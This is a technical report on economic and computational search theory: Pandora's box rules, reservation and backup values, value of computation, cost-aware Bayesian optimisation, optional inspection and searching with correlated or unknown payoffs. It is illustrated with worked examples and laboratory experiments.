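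The final choices hardly distinguish between the theories. With fixed time limits, the model's choice of row matched the subject's 54 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing. But two crude rules, which opened boxes column by column or row by row, matched 51 and 53 per cent of the time. The optimal strategy is too complex to compute, so the second experiment tests the one-step rule only against other simple rules.

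### Deciding how much to think

The one-step rule also offers a response to the *regress problem*. If thinking takes time and effort, a sensible agent should decide whether further thinking is worthwhile before doing it. But making that decision also takes thinking, so the agent should first decide whether the decision is worth making, and so on without end.

Models of optimal search avoid the regress by assuming that the agent finds the best strategy at no cost. *Bounded Rationality and Directed Cognition* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2005) points out that this may be inconsistent, since all other thinking in such a model has a cost. One defence is that the agent has already learned the best strategy from experience.

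The one-step rule also treats its calculation as free, but that calculation is much smaller. In the second experiment, an optimal searcher would have to track 17 quantities: the expected value of each row, the uncertainty left in each row, and the time remaining. The one-step rule splits this into eight problems with two quantities each. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, a student chooses among 17 places to live with eight attributes each. If what the student learns about one attribute can also bear on the others, an optimal plan has to take account of 9,452 quantities. Gabaix and colleagues acknowledge that even the one-step calculation is not really free and that they assume so only for convenience, which cuts the regress off early without solving it.

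This is a good reason to expect something like the one-step rule in complicated choices, but it doesn't explain game A. Calculating a reservation value in that game takes one division and one subtraction and only has to be done once, whereas one-step gains change whenever the subject finds a winner. Pandora's rule is therefore easy to apply there, although it is hard to think of.

The simpler calculation can also make the agent stop too soon. Gabaix and Laibson consider someone who compares two goods by thinking about them continuously. The estimated difference in value drifts up and down at random, with variance σ² per minute, and each minute costs q. The best policy is to stop when the estimated difference reaches σ²/(4q). The one-step rule stops at about 0.10σ²/q, even though its single step can be any length of time. If σ² is 100 and a minute costs 1, the optimal thinker stops at a difference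 of 25 and the one-step thinker at about 10. The one-step thinker commits to a length of time in advance, and so ignores the benefit of deciding whether to continue based on what they learn along the way.

### Computation as costly information

A chess program that analyses possible moves has a similar problem. Each calculation takes time and gives evidence about how good a move is, but only the move played affects the game. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed in 1968 that a program could choose its calculations by how much they are expected to improve its decision. Good had proved his theorem about free information the year before.

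Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory around 1990. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, they had the program choose the calculation with the highest *value of computation*, and stop and act when no calculation had a positive value. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, distinguishes two versions of this value. The dynamic version assumes the program will make the best use of all later calculations, while the myopic version, like the one-step rule, assumes it will act immediately after this one. When the goal is to choose the best available action, the myopic value is the value of information defined earlier in this report, before subtracting the cost.

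In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald called the one-step assumption "untenable in general". Even so, their Othello-playing program soundly beat a standard search method that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

The assumption causes more trouble when each calculation provides only weak evidence. Suppose a program is choosing between two moves. The first is known to win half the time. The second's chance of winning is unknown, so the program starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then simulates eight random games from the second move and wins three. The estimated chance of winning is now 0.4, and one more win would raise it only to 0.45. No single game can change the choice, so the one-step rule stops, however little computation a game takes. Three more wins in a row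 would raise the estimate to 0.54, so the optimal rule continues if each game takes little enough computation. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports that in searches through trees of possible moves, the one-step value of a single simulated game is frequently zero.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule recommends another calculation, the optimal rule also continues. The one-step rule therefore never stops too late, but it often stops too early. They also prove that the optimal number of calculations is, on average, no more than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each calculation. If perfect information would improve the choice by 10 and each calculation costs 0.5, the optimal rule makes at most 20 calculations on average, though any particular run may take many more.

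Their remedy resembles the several-box steps of Gabaix and colleagues. The program considers any number of further calculations, but only about one action at a time. In simulated choices among 25 actions, this "blinkered" rule did significantly better than every other rule they tested. The one-step rule stopped improving as the penalty for each calculation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single calculation could change the choice. A related rule, which estimated the value of a batch of simulated games, also improved a small-board Go program. It won up to 64 per cent of its games against the program's usual search method. Part of the improvement came from stopping early on easy moves and saving the unused simulations for later moves.

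The usual method in Go treated the choice of simulations as a bandit problem. Hay and colleagues object that a gambler loses money by pulling a bad machine, while a program loses only time by simulating a bad move. Bandit rules therefore avoid unpromising moves too much, and they don't determine when to stop simulating.

Some real problems lie between the two. An advertiser, for example, may show an advert every day but have to pay for a trial to learn how well it works. Schur, Lago and Fiez prove in *The Price of Knowledge* that such an agent loses nothing by doing all its learning first and then repeating a single action. The agent can move the paid observations in any other plan to the front. The remaining rounds reveal nothing, so the agent can draw one action at random from those the plan would have used in them, repeat it, and get the same reward on average. The proof assumes that each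 action's quality stays constant.

### Reservation values for expensive experiments

Engineers use Bayesian optimisation to find good settings when each trial is expensive, for example when each one requires training a machine-learning model. A statistical model estimates the result of each untried setting and the uncertainty of that estimate. A standard method then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. This is the same as the one-step rule when all trials cost the same.

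When costs differ, the most popular method picks the trial with the highest expected improvement per unit of cost. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Astudillo and others showing that this method can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because it spends too much on cheap trials that can yield only small improvements. Suppose the budget is 100, one trial costs 100 and is equally likely to yield 100 or nothing, and many others cost 1 each and are equally likely to yield 2 or nothing. The expected improvement per unit of cost is 1 for the cheap trials and 0.5 for the expensive one. The method therefore starts with a cheap trial, which leaves too little budget for the expensive one. The best result it can then find is 2, whereas the expensive trial would have yielded 50 on average.

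Xie and colleagues choose the setting with the highest reservation value instead. This would be optimal if the settings' results were independent and the experimenter paid for each trial without a fixed budget. In practice, similar settings tend to give similar results, so a trial at one setting gives information about others. The method recalculates every reservation value after each trial, but it chooses the next trial as if the remaining settings were independent, ignoring what that trial will reveal about them. The one-step rule makes a different simplification by ignoring later trials.

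In tests with fixed budgets, reservation values matched or beat the strongest alternatives on most problems of medium difficulty. They made little difference on the easiest problems, where every method did well, or on the hardest, where no method did much better than choosing at random. They did poorly on a task in which a robot pushed objects, where methods based on expected improvement did best.

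The two approaches give the same answer about when to stop. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best result so far beats every remaining reservation value exactly when no remaining trial has an expected improvement greater than its cost. The same equivalence holds in the standard search model, but here the probabilities change after each trial. The experimenter has to decide how much computing time an improvement is worth, for example 1,000 seconds for one more percentage point of accuracy.

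They prove that an experimenter who stops in this way, and chooses trials by either reservation value or expected improvement per unit of cost, does at least as well on average as one who stops after the first trial. This guarantee is modest, but they found that many existing combinations of methods fail to meet it in practice. Their stopping rule ranked in the top three of seven on 21 to 28 of 35 model-training tasks, depending on the price of time and the method of choosing trials. In other tests, simpler stopping rules did better on two of three image datasets. The rule also depends on an accurate statistical model, and the model is often unstable at first, so in their main experiments they did not let the rule stop the search during the first 20 trials.

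*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies the stopping rule to language models. A common way to get a better answer from a model is to generate a fixed number of answers to the same question and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest. Each answer is a costly inspection, and all of them come from the same distribution, so the only decision is when to stop. The distribution of scores is unknown in advance, so the paper's method estimates the threshold while generating answers. On two standard sets of questions, it matched the quality of the fixed-number approach with 15 to 35 per cent fewer answers on average.

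## Choosing an option without inspecting it

A student can usually accept a school's offer without going to the visit day, and a firm can hire a promising candidate without an interview. Pandora's rule leaves out this possibility, because it assumes that the agent must inspect an option before choosing it. Doval studied what changes when inspection is optional. The agent still inspects options one at a time and can return to earlier ones, but on stopping it may also take any option unseen. Taking option i unseen costs nothing and yields its expected value, μᵢ, on average. The equation for the best plan therefore gains one term:

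V(U, y) = max{ y, max_{i ∈ U} μᵢ, max_{i ∈ U} ( −cᵢ + E[V(U without i, max(y, xᵢ))] ) }

### The backup value

Suppose the agent has one uninspected option and a sure payoff s. If s is above the option's expected value, inspection is worthwhile when s is below the reservation value z, as before. If s is below the expected value, the value of inspecting is E[max(s − x, 0)]. The *backup value* b is the sure payoff at which this amount equals the search cost:

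c = E[max(b − x, 0)]

As long as b is below z, the best policy is as follows:

- If s is at or below b, take the option unseen.
- If s is between b and z, inspect the option and take the better of x and s.
- If s is at or above z, keep s.

School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and a visit costs 0.25. The school's backup value is 2, because a student with a sure option worth 2 has a 1/4 chance of gaining 1 by visiting rather than enrolling unseen, and this average gain equals the cost of the visit. Its reservation value is 4. A student with a job offer worth 1.5 should enrol unseen, despite a 1/4 chance that A is worse than the job, because a visit would gain 0.125 on average, which is less than it costs. A student with a job offer worth 3 should visit, which yields 3.25 on average after the cost.

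Raising the search cost brings the two cutoffs closer together. If a visit to A costs 0.5, the student should visit only when the alternative is worth between 2.33 and 3. At a cost of 0.625, both cutoffs equal 2.5, which is A's expected value and the value of the alternative at which information about A is most useful. At any higher cost, the student should never visit A. Doval shows that this remains true when other options are available, so the agent can treat an option with such a high search cost as a sure payoff equal to its expected value.

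The two cutoffs also give another way to write an option's expected value. The part of the payoff above z averages c, and so does the shortfall below b. The two cancel out, which means that

μ = E[min(max(x, b), z)]

Taking an option unseen is therefore worth as much, on average, as receiving its payoff with a floor of b and a ceiling of z. For school A, the floor and ceiling change the payoffs from 1, 2 and 5 to 2, 2 and 4, but the average is still 2.5. Inspecting the option is worth as much, after subtracting the inspection cost, as receiving its payoff with the same ceiling and a floor of s, since the agent can fall back on s. The agent should inspect the option if s is higher than b, and take it unseen if b is higher than s.

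### Two schools

The example now also includes school B, which is worth 0 or 3 with equal chance and has the same search cost, and an outside option worth 0. B's reservation value is 2.5 and its backup value is 0.5. When inspection was required, visiting A first was better, by 2.5625 to 2.5. If inspection is optional, the main plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Average payoff of the school chosen | Average cost of visits | Average net result | Chance of learning A's payoff | Chance of learning B's payoff |
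|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrol at A unseen | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit A, then B unless A is worth 5 | 3 | 0.4375 | 2.5625 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Visit B, then visit A if B is worth 3, or enrol at A unseen if B is worth 0 | 3 | 0.375 | 2.625 | 1/2 | 1 |

The student should now visit B first. If B is worth 0, A is certain to be better, so the student can enrol at A without visiting it. This saves the cost of visiting A half the time. Starting with A saves the cost of visiting B only a quarter of the time. Being able to take B unseen doesn't help in that case, because even if A turns out to be worth 1, that is above B's backup value.

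Without the offer from B, the student would enrol at A without visiting. Both of B's cutoffs are lower than A's, so B is the worse school both to visit and to take unseen. Yet B's offer gives the student a reason to make one visit, and sometimes two.

### Why one number per option is no longer enough

When inspection is required, an agent can only inspect an uninspected option, and the reservation value measures how good the option is to inspect. When inspection is optional, the agent can also keep the option as a backup and take it unseen if the others turn out to be poor. Inspecting it removes this possibility. A high reservation value is a reason to inspect an option early, while a high backup value is a reason to leave it until last. School A has both the higher reservation value and the higher backup value, so the two reasons conflict.

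Doval points out that two sets of options can have the same backup and reservation values but different optimal policies, so these values alone don't determine which option to visit first. Suppose A were worth 0, 2 or 4.5, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8 and 1/2. Its backup value would still be 2 and its reservation value 4, and B is unchanged. But the student would now stop after visiting A half the time, and should visit it first. Starting with A yields 3.03 on average, compared with 3 for starting with B.

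The best policy therefore depends on the whole payoff distributions, but the cutoffs still rule out some policies. Once the best payoff found is at least as high as every remaining backup value, the agent gains nothing by taking an option unseen and should follow Pandora's rule from then on. The student reaches this point on finding that B is worth 3.

At the other extreme, the agent should take an option unseen at once if its backup value is at least as high as the best payoff found and every other reservation value. Doval also proves a weaker condition, which is necessary but not sufficient. Taking an option unseen can be optimal only if its expected value is at least as high as every other reservation value, and its backup value is at least as high as every other expected value and the best payoff found. School A meets this weaker condition, yet the student should visit B. The visit helps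 only because a student who finds a 3 at B can then visit A. She would gain nothing from visiting B if she then had to choose between B and an unseen A.

### When Pandora's order is still right

Doval found several conditions under which the agent should follow the usual inspection order and stopping rule until one option is left, and then apply the rule for a single option.

The simplest condition is that options with higher reservation values have lower backup values. The best option to inspect is then the worst one to keep as an uninspected fallback, so the two reasons no longer conflict. This happens when the search costs are equal and the options have the same expected value but differ in how widely their payoffs are spread. Suppose one option pays 0 or 100 and another pays 25 or 75, all with equal chance, and each costs 10 to inspect. The riskier option has a reservation value of 80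 and a backup value of 20, while the safer one has a reservation value of 55 and a backup value of 45. An agent who inspects the riskier option first takes it if it pays 100 and otherwise takes the safer option uninspected, for an average of 65 after inspection costs. Starting with the safer option yields an average of 55.

Pandora's order is also optimal when all options have the same search cost, their payoff distributions are symmetric and differ only in their means, and no option's expected value exceeds another's reservation value.

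Doval also solved a class of problems in which the usual order, highest reservation value first, can fail. Each option pays either a prize or a lower amount that is the same for all options, and all inspection costs are equal. Suppose option A pays 10 with probability 0.5, option B pays 12 with probability 0.2, both otherwise pay nothing, and each inspection costs 1. Their reservation values are 8 and 7. If inspection is required, starting with A yields 4.7 on average and starting with B yields 4.6. If inspection is optional, the agent inspects only one option under either order, keeping the prize if it finds one and taking the other option unseen if it doesn't. Starting with the likelier prize therefore no longer saves on inspection costs. Starting with B now yields 5.4 on average and starting with A yields 5.2, because when both options contain their prizes, an agent who starts with B gets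 12 instead of 10.

With more than two options of this kind, the agent may depart from Pandora's order by setting aside the option with the highest reservation value. It then searches the others as if that option were a sure payoff, and takes it without inspection if none of the others is good enough. Finding the best policy for N options requires at most 4N numbers.

### When the order depends on what the agent finds

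Suppose the student has a third offer, from school C, which also costs 0.25 to visit. C is worth 0 with probability 2/3, 10 with probability 1/20, and otherwise 1.8. It has the highest reservation value of the three schools, 5, and the lowest backup value, 0.375, and the student should visit it first. The next step depends on the result:

- If C is worth 10, the student enrols there.
- If C is worth 0, the student is back to the problem with two schools and should visit B next. This yields 2.625, compared with 2.5625 for visiting A.
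- If C is worth 1.8, the student should visit A next. This yields 2.6625, compared with 2.625 for visiting B.

Holding A in reserve benefits a student with nothing in hand much more than one who already has 1.8, because A's backup value is only 2. No fixed order of visits is right in both cases. Depending on earlier results, the student also either visits A or enrolls there unseen.

In Doval's original example, C's middle payoff is 1.5, and the student is indifferent between visiting A next and visiting B next because both yield 2.625. If the middle payoff is any higher, A is the better choice. *Pricing Pandora's Boxes* (Chawla, Christou and colleagues, 2026) gives another example in which the order must depend on the first result, even though each option has only two possible payoffs.

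### A policy with two phases

*Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2022) and *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) independently proved that there is always an optimal policy with at most two phases. In the first phase, the agent inspects options in a fixed order, holding the last one in reserve. If every inspected payoff stays below the threshold for its stage, the agent takes the reserve option without inspecting it. If a payoff passes its threshold, the agent switches permanently to Pandora's rule and must inspect any remaining option, including the reserve, before choosing it.

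For the student with three schools, the first phase is to visit C, then B, then enrol at A unseen. The thresholds are 1.5 after visiting C and 2 after visiting B. A student who finds 1.8 at C therefore switches to Pandora's rule and visits A next. A student who finds 0 at C continues to B, and switches if B is worth 3.

At most one option is ever a candidate for being taken without inspection. Fu and colleagues credit this result to 2008 work by Guha and others on wireless devices, which can use time and energy to test a channel or transmit on it untested. In Beyhaghi and Cai's proof, the best payoff found so far doesn't affect what the agent can expect if it is below the threshold, because the agent will end up with something better. The agent can therefore act as if it had found nothing, so it needs only a single sequence of inspections, ending with the one option it might take uninspected.

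### Finding the best policy

The agent must still work out which option to hold in reserve and in what order to inspect the others during the first phase. Fu and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard, so a method that solved every such problem quickly would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a quick method. When inspection is required, the agent only has to solve one equation per option and sort the answers.

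The proof starts from the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Fu and colleagues turn each number into an option and add two more. The first has a high search cost and a high reservation value. It is worth keeping in reserve because taking it without inspection saves a large cost, but it is also the best option to inspect next if the agent finds a middling payoff. The second acts as a divider. The best order places some of the numbered options before the divider and the rest after it, and these two groups form the most even split of the list. The problem is hard even if every payoff is 0, 1/2 or 1 and the agent already knows the thresholds, so the difficulty comes entirely from finding the best order. If every payoff is 0 or 1, a fast method exists.

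The better of two simple policies still earns at least half of the optimum. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019) begin with these policies in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*. One follows Pandora's rule as if inspection were required, and the other takes the option with the highest expected value without inspecting it. Any policy's result is the sum of what it earns from inspected options, after search costs, and what it earns from options taken uninspected. Pandora's rule earns at least as much as the inspected part, and the best uninspected option is worth at least as much as the uninspected part, so the better of the two earns at least half of the sum.

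A *committing policy* does better. Before starting, the agent chooses at most one option that it will never inspect and treats it as a sure payoff equal to its expected value. It then applies Pandora's rule to the rest. With n options there are only n + 1 such policies, one for each option that could go uninspected and one that sets none aside. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best of them earns at least 63 per cent of the optimum, and at least 80 per cent when there are two options. Guha and others had shown in 2008 that 80 per cent is achievable with any number of options, provided that each has finitely many possible payoffs. Beyhaghi and Cai extended the 80 per cent guarantee for committing policies to all payoff distributions. That guarantee cannot be improved, because in some problems with two options the best committing policy earns barely more than 80 per cent.

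The loss is often much smaller. For the student with schools A and B, the best committing policy is to ignore the possibility of enrolling unseen and follow Pandora's rule. This yields 2.5625, or about 98 per cent of the optimum.

Both 2022 papers also give methods that come as close to the optimum as the agent likes. For any fixed shortfall, such as 1 per cent, computing time grows manageably with the number of options, but it grows steeply as the permitted shortfall shrinks.

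Scully and Doval (2024), in *Local hedging approximately solves Pandora's box problems with nonobligatory inspection*, consider a buyer who must buy an item and wants to minimise the price paid plus the cost of learning prices. For each item, the buyer calculates a reservation price and a probability, then uses the probability to decide at random whether to require inspection before purchase or rule out inspection entirely. If the buyer follows Weitzman's rule under these restrictions, the expected total cost is at most a third above the optimum. The method also works when the buyer needs several items that fit together, such as the links of a network, where there are too many committing policies to compare one by one. The guarantee applies to minimising costs and does not automatically extend to maximising payoffs.

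### How the price of one inspection affects another

Chawla and colleagues study a seller who charges for inspections, such as a home inspector whose client is choosing a house. If the client is considering only one house and must have it inspected before buying, the inspector can charge up to the house's expected value. If inspection is optional and the house is certain to be worth at least as much to the client as buying nothing, the client won't pay for an inspection, because no report could change the decision.

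When an agent must inspect any option before choosing it, raising the cost of inspecting other options never makes the agent less likely to inspect a given option. Chawla and colleagues show that raising these costs can have that effect when inspection is optional. In a version of their example with ten options, one is worth 20 or 0 with equal probability and costs 2 to inspect. Each of the other nine is worth 10 with probability 1/10 and 0 otherwise.

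If inspecting the nine is free, the agent inspects them all and finds a 10 about 61 per cent of the time. When it finds one, it also inspects the favourite, because it can keep the 10 if the favourite turns out to be a zero. Inspecting the favourite then yields 13 on average after its cost, compared with 10 without inspection. If the agent finds no 10, it takes the favourite without inspecting it. If inspecting each of the nine costs 1, the agent inspects none of them, and without a good alternative it has no reason to inspect the favourite either. The chance that it inspects the favourite falls from 61 per cent to zero, even though the cost of that inspection hasn't changed.

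### An experiment with two boxes

Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris (2022), in *Pandora's Rules in the Laboratory*, tested whether people change their order of inspection when they can choose an option without inspecting it. Sixty subjects at the University of Cyprus each played 100 rounds, half with required inspection and half with optional. Every round offered a risky box, which held 100 coins with probability 0.25 and was otherwise empty, and a safe box, which held X coins with probability 0.5 and was otherwise empty. X varied between 41 and 99 from round to round, and subjects knew its value. Opening a box cost 20 coins.

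With required inspection, starting with the risky box yields an average of 0.375X − 10, and starting with the safe box yields an average of 0.5X − 17.5. The subject should therefore open the risky box first only if X is below 60. With optional inspection, the subject should always open the risky box first, because it has the larger prize, and take the safe box without opening it if the risky one is empty.

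Subjects in the optional version still had to open at least one box, so that both groups faced the same first choice. At a cost of 20 coins, subjects free to skip inspection would have done best to take a box unseen in every round. When X is 80, for example, taking the safe box unseen would yield 40 on average, compared with 35 for opening the risky box first. The experiment therefore tests which box people open first, but not whether they know when to open none.

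The success rates in this table are averages of each subject's own rate.

| | Required inspection | Optional inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which subjects opened the risky box first | 31.1% | 76.3% |
| Rounds in which they should have done so | about 32% | 100% |
| Success rate, first move | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| Success rate, first move, last 50 rounds | 75.6% | 82.7% |
| Success rate, all moves in a round | 58.1% | 75.1% |
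| Success rate, all moves in a round, last 50 rounds | 58.9% | 82.2% |

Subjects responded strongly to the change in the rules, and in the predicted direction. About a quarter of their first moves under required inspection were wrong, but the 31 per cent average was still close to optimal because they opened the safe box when they should have opened the risky one about as often as they made the opposite mistake. Someone who opened the safe box first in every round, without looking at X, would have been right about 68 per cent of the time, not far below the subjects' 74 per cent.

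The mistakes cost subjects little money. When X is 80, opening the wrong box first costs 2.5 coins on average under either set of rules. Sixty coins were worth one euro, and only five of the 100 rounds counted towards a subject's pay.

When inspection was required, many subjects who began correctly made mistakes later in the round. Risk aversion could explain some of these mistakes. A subject who finds the safe box empty should pay 20 coins for a one-in-four chance of winning 100, but Lykopoulos and colleagues calculate that a sufficiently risk-averse person would stop instead.

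Subjects earned 14.7 coins more per round when inspection was optional than when it was required. With perfect play, the gap would have been about 13 coins, mostly because optional inspection avoided the cost of a second inspection. Subjects made more mistakes when inspection was required, which probably widened the gap a little.

Only subjects with optional inspection improved with practice. Their best first move was the same in every round, whereas under required inspection it changed with X. To test whether this explained the difference, Lykopoulos and colleagues ran further sessions in which X never changed. Subjects improved under both sets of rules when X was always 90, but under neither when it was always 50.

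## When one inspection changes the value of the next

Pandora's rule assumes that inspecting one option reveals nothing about the others (independence) and that the cost of an inspection doesn't depend on which other inspections the agent makes (additive costs). Under these assumptions, an inspection affects the rest of the search only by raising the best payoff found so far, so the agent can calculate each option's reservation value at the start and never revise it.

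Many real searches break one or both assumptions. Unless stated otherwise, the agent in the examples below must inspect an option before choosing it and can return to any option inspected earlier.

### Correlated payoffs

Suppose an oil company knows that exactly one of two sites, each equally likely, holds oil worth 100. Drilling at either of these sites costs 20, and the company must drill at a site before it can use it. Drilling at one site, and then at the other if the first is dry, nets 70 on average. A third site costs 5 to drill and holds oil worth 1 if the first site holds the oil worth 100, and nothing otherwise. Its reservation value is −4.5, so Pandora's rule would never inspect it. But drilling there first reveals which of the other two sites to use, so the company drills only that one and nets 100 − 20 − 5 = 75.

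The third site is worth inspecting only for what it reveals about the others, and its reservation value doesn't include that benefit. The company must also be able to choose its second site after seeing the first result. Suppose any one of 99 sites could be the good one, and the exact amount of oil in the cheap site identifies which it is. A company that can use this clue needs two wells, while one that fixes its order in advance needs 50 on average.

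In practice, the company might not know how to read the clue. Bansal, Huang and Zhu (2025), in *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem*, credit Shuchi Chawla and others (2020) with observing that an agent cannot learn such a code from past cases. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, the number of cases needed even to come near the best plan grows exponentially with the number of options. Even when all the probabilities are known, nobody had, as of 2025, a fast method that always came within a fixed factor of the best plan, and finding one was equivalent to an open problem about decision trees.

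Researchers have therefore set an easier standard, the best policy that fixes its order in advance but can stop at any time. Even this is hard to match. Suppose a machine has one of ten equally likely faults, and a mechanic can try three repairs, each of which takes an hour. Repair 2 fixes five of the faults, and repair 3 fixes the other five. Repair 1 fixes six, three from each group. A mechanic who always tries the repair most likely to work starts with repair 1 and takes 1.6 hours on average. Trying repair 2 and then, if needed, repair 3 takes 1.5 hours on average.

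In 2004 Uriel Feige and others proved that this greedy method's average is never more than four times the best possible. They also proved that no fast method can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The repair problem is a special case of search with correlated payoffs, where the agent wants to minimise the price paid plus the cost of searching, so the same limit applies to the general problem. For the general problem, Chawla and others achieved a factor of 9.22 in 2020, and a generalised version of Weitzman's rule achieved 4.43 in 2023.

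Bansal and colleagues reached a factor of four. Their method first solves an easier problem in which the agent can divide each moment among several options. It then draws a random order in which options that received more time early on tend to come first. The agent stops once the time spent, measured on an adjusted clock, is at least half the lowest price found, because waiting for a better option would then cost more than taking the cheapest one found.

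These guarantees apply only to minimising costs. When the goal is to maximise the payoff minus the search costs, no fast method can guarantee any fixed fraction of what the best fixed order earns, because a small percentage increase in costs can remove most of the net payoff. If the best plan spends 99 to find a payoff of 100, a plan that finds the same payoff but spends 1 per cent more nets 0.01 instead of 1.

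### When the distribution is unknown

Payoffs are also correlated from the agent's point of view when the agent doesn't know how good the options generally are. Suppose each application costs a worker 0.3 and brings an offer worth between 1 and 4, and the worker is 90 per cent sure that the market is poor. The probabilities in this table come from *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (Lehrer and Li, 2026).

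| Offer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in a poor market | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Probability in a good market | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

If the first offer is 1, the worker becomes 98.8 per cent sure that the market is poor. Another application would then improve on the offer by only 0.19 on average, which is less than it costs. If the first offer is 2, the probability of a poor market falls to 37.5 per cent, and another application would improve on the offer by 0.38 on average, which is more than it costs. The worker should therefore accept the worse offer but keep looking after the better one. Rothschild showed in 1974 that the same can happen to a shopper who is unsure about the distribution of prices.

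The one-step rule can also fail, even though all the applications look identical beforehand. Suppose the worker already has a job worth 1 and hasn't yet applied anywhere. One application would gain 0.299 on average and costs 0.3, so a worker following the one-step rule wouldn't apply. But there is a 9.6 per cent chance of an offer of 2, which would make a further application worth 0.076 more than it costs. With this possibility included, the average gain from applying is about 0.006 after costs.

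### When a threshold still works

Reservation values remain useful if finding a good payoff doesn't raise them too much. Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, considers an agent who faces several kinds of option and learns about each kind by inspecting examples of it. His condition is that, after each inspection, the reservation value for that kind either doesn't rise or ends up no higher than the payoff just found. The worker's problem violates this condition, because an offer of 2 raises the reservation value from about 1 to 2.36, which is more than the offer.

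When the condition holds, the agent should recalculate the reservation values after every inspection and apply Pandora's rule to the new ones. Adam illustrates this with red and green boxes, each of which pays 1 or nothing and costs 0.1 to open. The searcher initially gives red boxes a 50 per cent chance of paying and green ones 30 per cent, and moves these estimates towards the success rates observed. If every box is empty, the search goes as follows.

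| Red boxes opened | Green boxes opened | Reservation value, red | Reservation value, green | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.67 | Open a red box |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.67 | Open a green box |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 | Open a red box |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.33 | Open a red box |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | Open a green box |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | Open a red box |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Stop with nothing |

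A searcher who knew that the initial probabilities were right would open all the red boxes before any green one and would not give up while any box remained, whereas the learner switches back and forth between colors and eventually stops.

The searcher doesn't need to give extra weight to informative boxes. Suppose one blue box and many orange ones currently have the same reservation value. Opening an orange box first is no better than opening the blue one first, even though it also teaches the searcher about the other orange boxes. If the search continues, what the searcher has learned can only lower the value of the remaining orange boxes, so the blue box and one orange box are the two best to open, in either order.

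Adam's result requires that one kind of option reveal nothing about another, so it would not apply to the oil company's problem. The condition on reservation values holds for several standard ways of learning, including the one in the table, which averages an initial guess with the observed frequencies. According to Lehrer and Li, a similar condition fails when payoffs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean.

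### Learning only that an option is no better

People often learn little about options that turn out worse than what they already have. For example, a rejected applicant may find out only that the job would not have beaten their present one. Lehrer and Li study an agent who sees a payoff if it beats the best so far and otherwise learns only that it doesn't. The agent knows that payoffs come from one of two distributions, but not which one. Lehrer and Li find that this lack of detail often makes a simple threshold rule optimal when it otherwise would not be.

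In one job-search example, offers of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 in a poor market and 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 in a good one. Suppose a worker thinks the two markets are equally likely and already has an offer of 3. If the worker sees another 3, the probability of a good market rises to 80 per cent. The threshold rule fails here because further search now looks more attractive even though the best offer hasn't improved. If the worker learns only that the new offer is no better than 3, the probability of a good market falls to 40 per cent. With this less detailed information, only a better offer can raise that probability, and a better offer also leaves less to gain from further search.

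Lehrer and Li work out when the worker should stop applying. The present job is worth 2, each application costs 1, and the worker starts out 95 per cent sure that the market is good. Another application is worth its cost as long as the probability of a poor market is below 2/9, or about 22 per cent. Each rejection multiplies the odds of a poor market by four, which raises the probability from 5 to 17 per cent and then to 46 per cent. The second rejection in a row takes it past the threshold, so the worker should stop there.

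The result requires that the odds in favour of the better distribution never reverse direction as the payoff rises. The earlier example does not meet this condition, since an offer of 2 is evidence of a good market and an offer of 3 is weak evidence of a poor one. The threshold rule fails there even with the loss of detail. The loss of detail does not benefit the worker, because someone who sees every offer exactly can ignore the extra detail and do at least as well, though their best rule may be harder to find.

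### An experiment on learning while searching

In *Learning while shopping*, Casner (2020) tested whether people lower their standards as they learn about a distribution. Each of 81 people at Ohio State University completed seven searches with a known distribution and seven with an unknown one, including two unpaid practice searches of each kind. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 700 and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. The average was always 350 in the known version. In the unknown version, the computer picked a new average for each search, and all subjects knew about it was that every value between 150 and 550 was equally likely.

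Each draw cost 5. Before every draw, subjects stated the lowest payoff they would accept, so Casner could record their thresholds directly instead of inferring them from when they stopped. A draw above the stated minimum ended the search. After a lower draw, subjects could state a new minimum and draw again, or pay 5 to take the best earlier payoff.

With the known distribution, the best threshold is always 475, and the search takes 9.5 draws on average. With the unknown distribution, the threshold starts at 593 and then falls. It starts high because a high first draw is also a sign that other payoffs are high. It falls because any draw good enough to raise the threshold is also good enough to end the search, so anyone still searching has seen disappointing draws. For example, a searcher who draws 550 and then 520 should lower the threshold to about 540 and go back to the 550. Learning can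 therefore explain why people return to options they passed over. In the standard model with identical options, they should do so only after inspecting every option.

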